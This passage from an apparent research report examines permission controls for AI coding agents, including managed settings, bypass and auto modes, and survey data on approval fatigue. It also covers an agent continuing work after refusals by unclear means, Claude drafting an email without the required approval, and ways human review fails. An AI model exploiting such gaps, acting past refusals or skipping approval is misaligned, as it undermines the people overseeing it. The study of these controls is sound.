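These announcements identify the intended buyers but not who asked for the features. GitHub may have been following a competitor. By May, Anthropic's Claude Code had a setting called `disableBypassPermissionsMode`, which administrators turned on with the value "disable". GitHub used the same name and value in June, and its policy file has the same name as Anthropic's, so it probably borrowed the design, as OpenAI seems to have done with hooks. Customers may also have asked for the setting, since GitHub and Anthropic both sell to businesses and some companies use both products.

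Health care provides the best evidence of outside pressure. Under HIPAA, an organisation needs a contract with any company that processes patient data on its behalf. OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* makes customers responsible for a managed configuration that meets their own requirements for using Codex with such data. Anthropic goes further, since its HIPAA contract covers Claude Code only if the organisation's owner also applies a special configuration. Anthropic offers these customers a settings template that includes a sandbox, a list of permitted network addresses and protection for passwords.

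HIPAA, which applies only in the United States, gives hospitals there a reason to adopt managed settings whether or not their developers want them. The law has no provisions specific to coding agents, so vendors turned its general legal duty into these particular controls.

Public requests from customers are weaker evidence. Both ramoz and the Cursor user who asked for hooks had companies in mind. Classmethod, a consultancy, says it gets many questions from organisations about rules and settings, but it sells such advice and so has an interest in saying this. Contracts and security questionnaires would show much more, but companies keep them private.

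When large customers get a control built, other users may not benefit from it. All three vendors reserve online policies for business plans. Individuals can install a policy file on their own computers, and Anthropic's *Set up Claude Code for your organization* recommends delivering policies locally for organisations without one of its business plans. Kevin Debenedetti's *Claude Code* describes a personal policy that requires the sandbox and forbids the agent to commit or push code. The file belongs to the computer's administrator account, so that Claude Code can't rewrite its own rules. But few individuals are likely to set up such a policy, and those who do also have the password to undo it.

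Copilot's sandbox is available to everyone, so individuals may have benefited from work that GitHub did for businesses. But a company can require the sandbox for thousands of developers, while each individual has to find the setting. The needs of large customers can also delay a change. For example, auto mode became the default for large customers later than it did for individuals.

Managed settings also apply only to the tool that reads them. Anthropic acknowledges that a Claude Code policy doesn't restrict a developer who uses Anthropic's models through another program. If a company's policy is strict enough to slow people down, some may switch to an unapproved tool, where the company's rules wouldn't be enforced and their work wouldn't appear in its Claude Code logs.

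## How developers use, loosen or switch off safeguards

Unless an employer fixes the settings, developers choose how much safeguards interrupt them. They can skim the approval prompts, write rules that remove them, or start the agent in bypass mode. Evidence of what they do comes mainly from developers' self-reports in surveys and from vendors' usage data.

### What developers approve and refuse

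Salerno and colleagues interviewed the 18 practitioners between June and August 2026, then used the answers to design the survey. Of the 115 people who took it, 107 answered the questions about permissions.

| Reaction | Request or circumstance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to approve | Read-only access | 98.1% |
| More likely to approve | Agent works in an isolated environment | 82.2% |
| More likely to approve | Access has clear limits | 81.3% |
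| Less likely to approve | Deleting files | 69.2% |
| Less likely to approve | Action doesn't fit the task | 67.3% |
| Would never approve | Access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Would never approve | Access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| Would never approve | Full administrator access | 56.1% |
| Would never approve | Deletion | 23.4% |

Nearly all developers are comfortable giving an agent read-only access, but most would never let one see sensitive data. These preferences can conflict, because displaying a `.env` file is a read-only action that reveals the passwords in it. Many agents also read files without asking, so developers may never get the chance to refuse.

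People take more care when an action could do more damage. In the survey, 76.6% of respondents look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% look more closely at unexpected requests. Interviewees also considered whether they could undo the action. One keeps backups and prefers to carry out any justified deletion by hand.

Trust makes people less careful. Of the respondents, 57.0% are more likely to approve a request if they trust the tool or its vendor, and 31.8% watch an agent less closely once it has worked reliably. A good record is a fair reason to expect fewer accidental mistakes, but it gives little reason to worry less about prompt injection, because an agent that has worked reliably for months can still read a malicious web page.

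The evidence on time pressure comes mostly from the interviews. One developer described having three hours to deliver something, letting the agent generate it, testing the result and shipping it without reading the code. Another often approves requests without much thought when rushing to finish. In the survey, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes skip or cut short their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure.

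Respondents probably overestimate how careful they are. While 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, and 20.6% admitted approving by default. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command, though the two studies aren't directly comparable. The survey relied on volunteers from professional contacts and online communities, who may have stronger views about permissions than most developers.

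### When approval is only fatigue

A third of respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that similar requests kept coming up. Another said that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

Salerno and colleagues argue that a tool shouldn't treat repeated approval alone as proof that the user wants future requests approved automatically. If a developer approves forty package installations in a week, the tool's record is the same whether they judged all forty to be safe or stopped reading after the tenth. A tool that learned from that record would install the next package without asking, even if the package was malicious. Researchers have already built systems that use past decisions to predict which permissions a user will grant.

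In Anthropic's tester study, people refused the planted command far less often late in a session, even though it was clearly dangerous whenever it appeared. Fatigue explains this better than a settled preference for approving, which shouldn't depend on the number of earlier prompts. However, testers who got through 50 prompts may have been faster clickers from the start.

### Rules written in advance

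If people make poor decisions in the middle of a task, they might do better by setting rules beforehand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who supervised a simulated assistant. None of them worked in the software industry, and the tasks involved email, travel and shopping rather than code.

The simulated day had 18 actions. Eleven were needed for the participant's assigned tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond the request, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass.

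One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model reviewed the actions first, let eight run and left the other ten to the participant. The third group set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Judged every action | Model reviewed first | Wrote own rules |
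|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who judged every action, and 14.5 points less than those with the model's help. Only the larger gap remained reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

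Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. They explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. Before the task, participants had said the assistant should never take certain actions, but when later prompted about those actions, they approved them in 24 of 56 cases.

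The categories were broad, which gave participants a reason to avoid "never". A ban on spending would have blocked the airport ride as well as the lounge pass. But this can't fully explain the result, because 23 of 35 participants also chose "ask" for private data, where every action in the study was overreach. They couldn't have known that "never" would have blocked only overreach in that category.

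In the second group, the model sent all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved almost half of them. If it had blocked every action it was unsure about, it would have stopped all seven, but also three actions that the tasks required. Auto mode blocks without asking the user, which avoids these mistaken approvals but makes the automatic reviewer's own mistakes more serious.

The simulation had no real consequences, and the average participant finished in about 11 minutes. Yan also added people to the rule-writing group after the random assignment, though the gap was slightly wider among those originally assigned. The experiment compared three complete designs, so it can't show why the people with rules approved more when prompted. Developers, who understand commands and can write narrower rules, might do better. Still, 22.4% of the practitioners in the survey refuse blanket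 permission and prefer a prompt each time, which exposes them to the same problem.

Yan suggests that a tool could look for patterns in a user's approvals and propose a narrow rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient. Requiring the user to confirm the rule would be safer than silently learning from approvals, but a tired user may confirm it without reading it, too.

### Controls that products lack

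*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compares 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial products, of which only Codex is a coding agent. Michael and Roesner tried the products in May and June 2026 and found that each lacked a control.

| Product | Missing control |
|---|---|
| Claude chat | A way to make "Needs approval" always ask the user |
| Claude Cowork | A way to withdraw access to files within a session |
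| ChatGPT chat | A way to approve actions in advance |
| ChatGPT agent mode | Any permission settings for its remote browser |
| Codex | A way to use automatic review for some tools only |

In Claude chat, Michael and Roesner set creating email drafts to "Needs approval", but Claude created a draft without asking. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. Users could prevent it only by blocking the action or disconnecting the tool. In Claude Cowork, a new session started without the file permissions from earlier sessions, but reopening an earlier session restored them.

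Most of the products let users change or revoke a permission later, but only six of the 21 research proposals clearly did. The proposals put more effort into making rules easy to write and enforcing them without relying on a model's judgement. Michael and Roesner found that the products tended to offer a choice between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer that users can barely control.

That slightly understates the control Codex offers. The comparison concentrated on the app's menus, but developers can also write command rules in a settings file, as Trębacz and colleagues mention. Claude Code, which wasn't one of the five tools compared, also has detailed permission rules. Yet in a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 56.1% of practitioners wanted finer control over permissions or resources. Some may not know what their tools already offer, or may find it too much trouble to set up. The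 survey didn't record which tools people used, so we can't tell from it whether this is the case.

Developers also lack a way to reject an entire approach. One interviewee refused several requests while debugging with Codex. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new method respected the refusals. An agent that looks for an alternative after a refusal helps only when the developer objected to one particular command. Salerno and colleagues propose letting users distinguish between "you may not read my password file" and "don't do anything that needs my password".

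### How often developers turn off prompts

Experienced users are more likely to let Claude Code run without approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reported that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had reached 750 sessions. Individuals may have started using automatic approval more often as they gained experience, but people who disliked working this way may also have stopped using Claude Code before reaching 750 sessions.

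Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does before it stops or someone interrupts it.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to intervening when something goes wrong.

The reasons for interrupting make this less reassuring. Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a dangerous action wasn't among the five most common reasons. Interrupting is a good way to steer a long task, but it can come too late to stop a deletion, which can finish before anyone notices it.

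By August, a quarter of interactive sessions were starting in bypass mode, and many users who kept the prompts had weakened them. According to Anthropic, 5% had a rule that allowed every shell command, and another 43% had one that allowed any command run through a program such as Python or Node, which is nearly as broad. It isn't clear whether these are shares of all active command-line users, in which case almost everyone who wrote a rule removed most of the protection, or only of users who had written a rule, in which case about half did.

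Claude Code makes bypass mode slightly harder to reach than its other modes. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that users can't switch to it from the keyboard during a session unless they made it available at the start. In VS Code, choosing bypass mode affects only the current conversation, whereas a choice of manual or auto mode carries over to later ones. In terminal sessions, making bypass mode available also weakens plan mode, because Claude Code no longer blocks edits to source files before the user approves the plan.

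There is no public figure for how many users have turned on Claude Code's optional sandbox, which Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* introduced. There is also none for how many sessions have used bypass mode since auto mode became the default in August.

OpenAI hasn't published the share of Codex users who choose Full Access. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review accounts for most of the tokens (the units of text a model processes) that the Codex desktop app uses inside OpenAI. The share of people who use Auto-review could be much smaller, because long unattended sessions use many tokens. OpenAI's employees also can't choose Full Access, so their habits are poor evidence of what other developers would choose.

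### Two readings of bypass mode

When many people use bypass mode, a vendor may conclude that they want a safeguard that interrupts them less. Trębacz and colleagues take this view of Full Access in Codex. Some of the survey answers support it. Most respondents were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment, and one wanted to confine agents to selected folders and tools so that they wouldn't need constant attention. A vendor that takes this view has a reason to build automatic reviewers and better sandboxes, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done.

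The same behaviour could mean that users don't want a safeguard at all. In the survey, 40.2% let agents run with little active monitoring, and one interviewee just hoped for the best. That can be a considered choice, because most actions do no lasting damage. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, Claude judged only 0.8% to be irreversible, although it couldn't see the full context of each action. If users think the risk is small, they may turn off a new safeguard the first time it blocks their work. A vendor would then do better with protections that people rarely notice, such as checkpoints, or with restrictions that only an administrator can lift.

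Usage data alone can't show which reading is right. Some people in bypass mode are working inside a container, so they have replaced one safeguard with another. In February, Anthropic described the gradual rise in automatic approval as a sign of growing trust. In August, when it was making auto mode the default, it instead emphasised that people approve prompts out of habit. The two accounts are compatible, since the first concerns people who turn prompts off and the second concerns people who click through them, but each suited Anthropic's argument at the time.

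Auto mode sets aside broad allow rules, as if users had written them to avoid permission prompts and not because they wanted every Python command to run unchecked. The rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user switches to another mode.

A better test would be to offer people who use bypass mode a less intrusive safeguard and see how many accept it. Anthropic did something similar in August, when it invited some people whose default was another mode to switch to auto mode, but it hasn't published how many agreed. Gusto adopted auto mode to keep its engineers away from bypass mode, and Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions there since mid-May had included a refusal. The engineers could evidently work with a reviewer that sometimes blocked them, but the company had chosen it for them.
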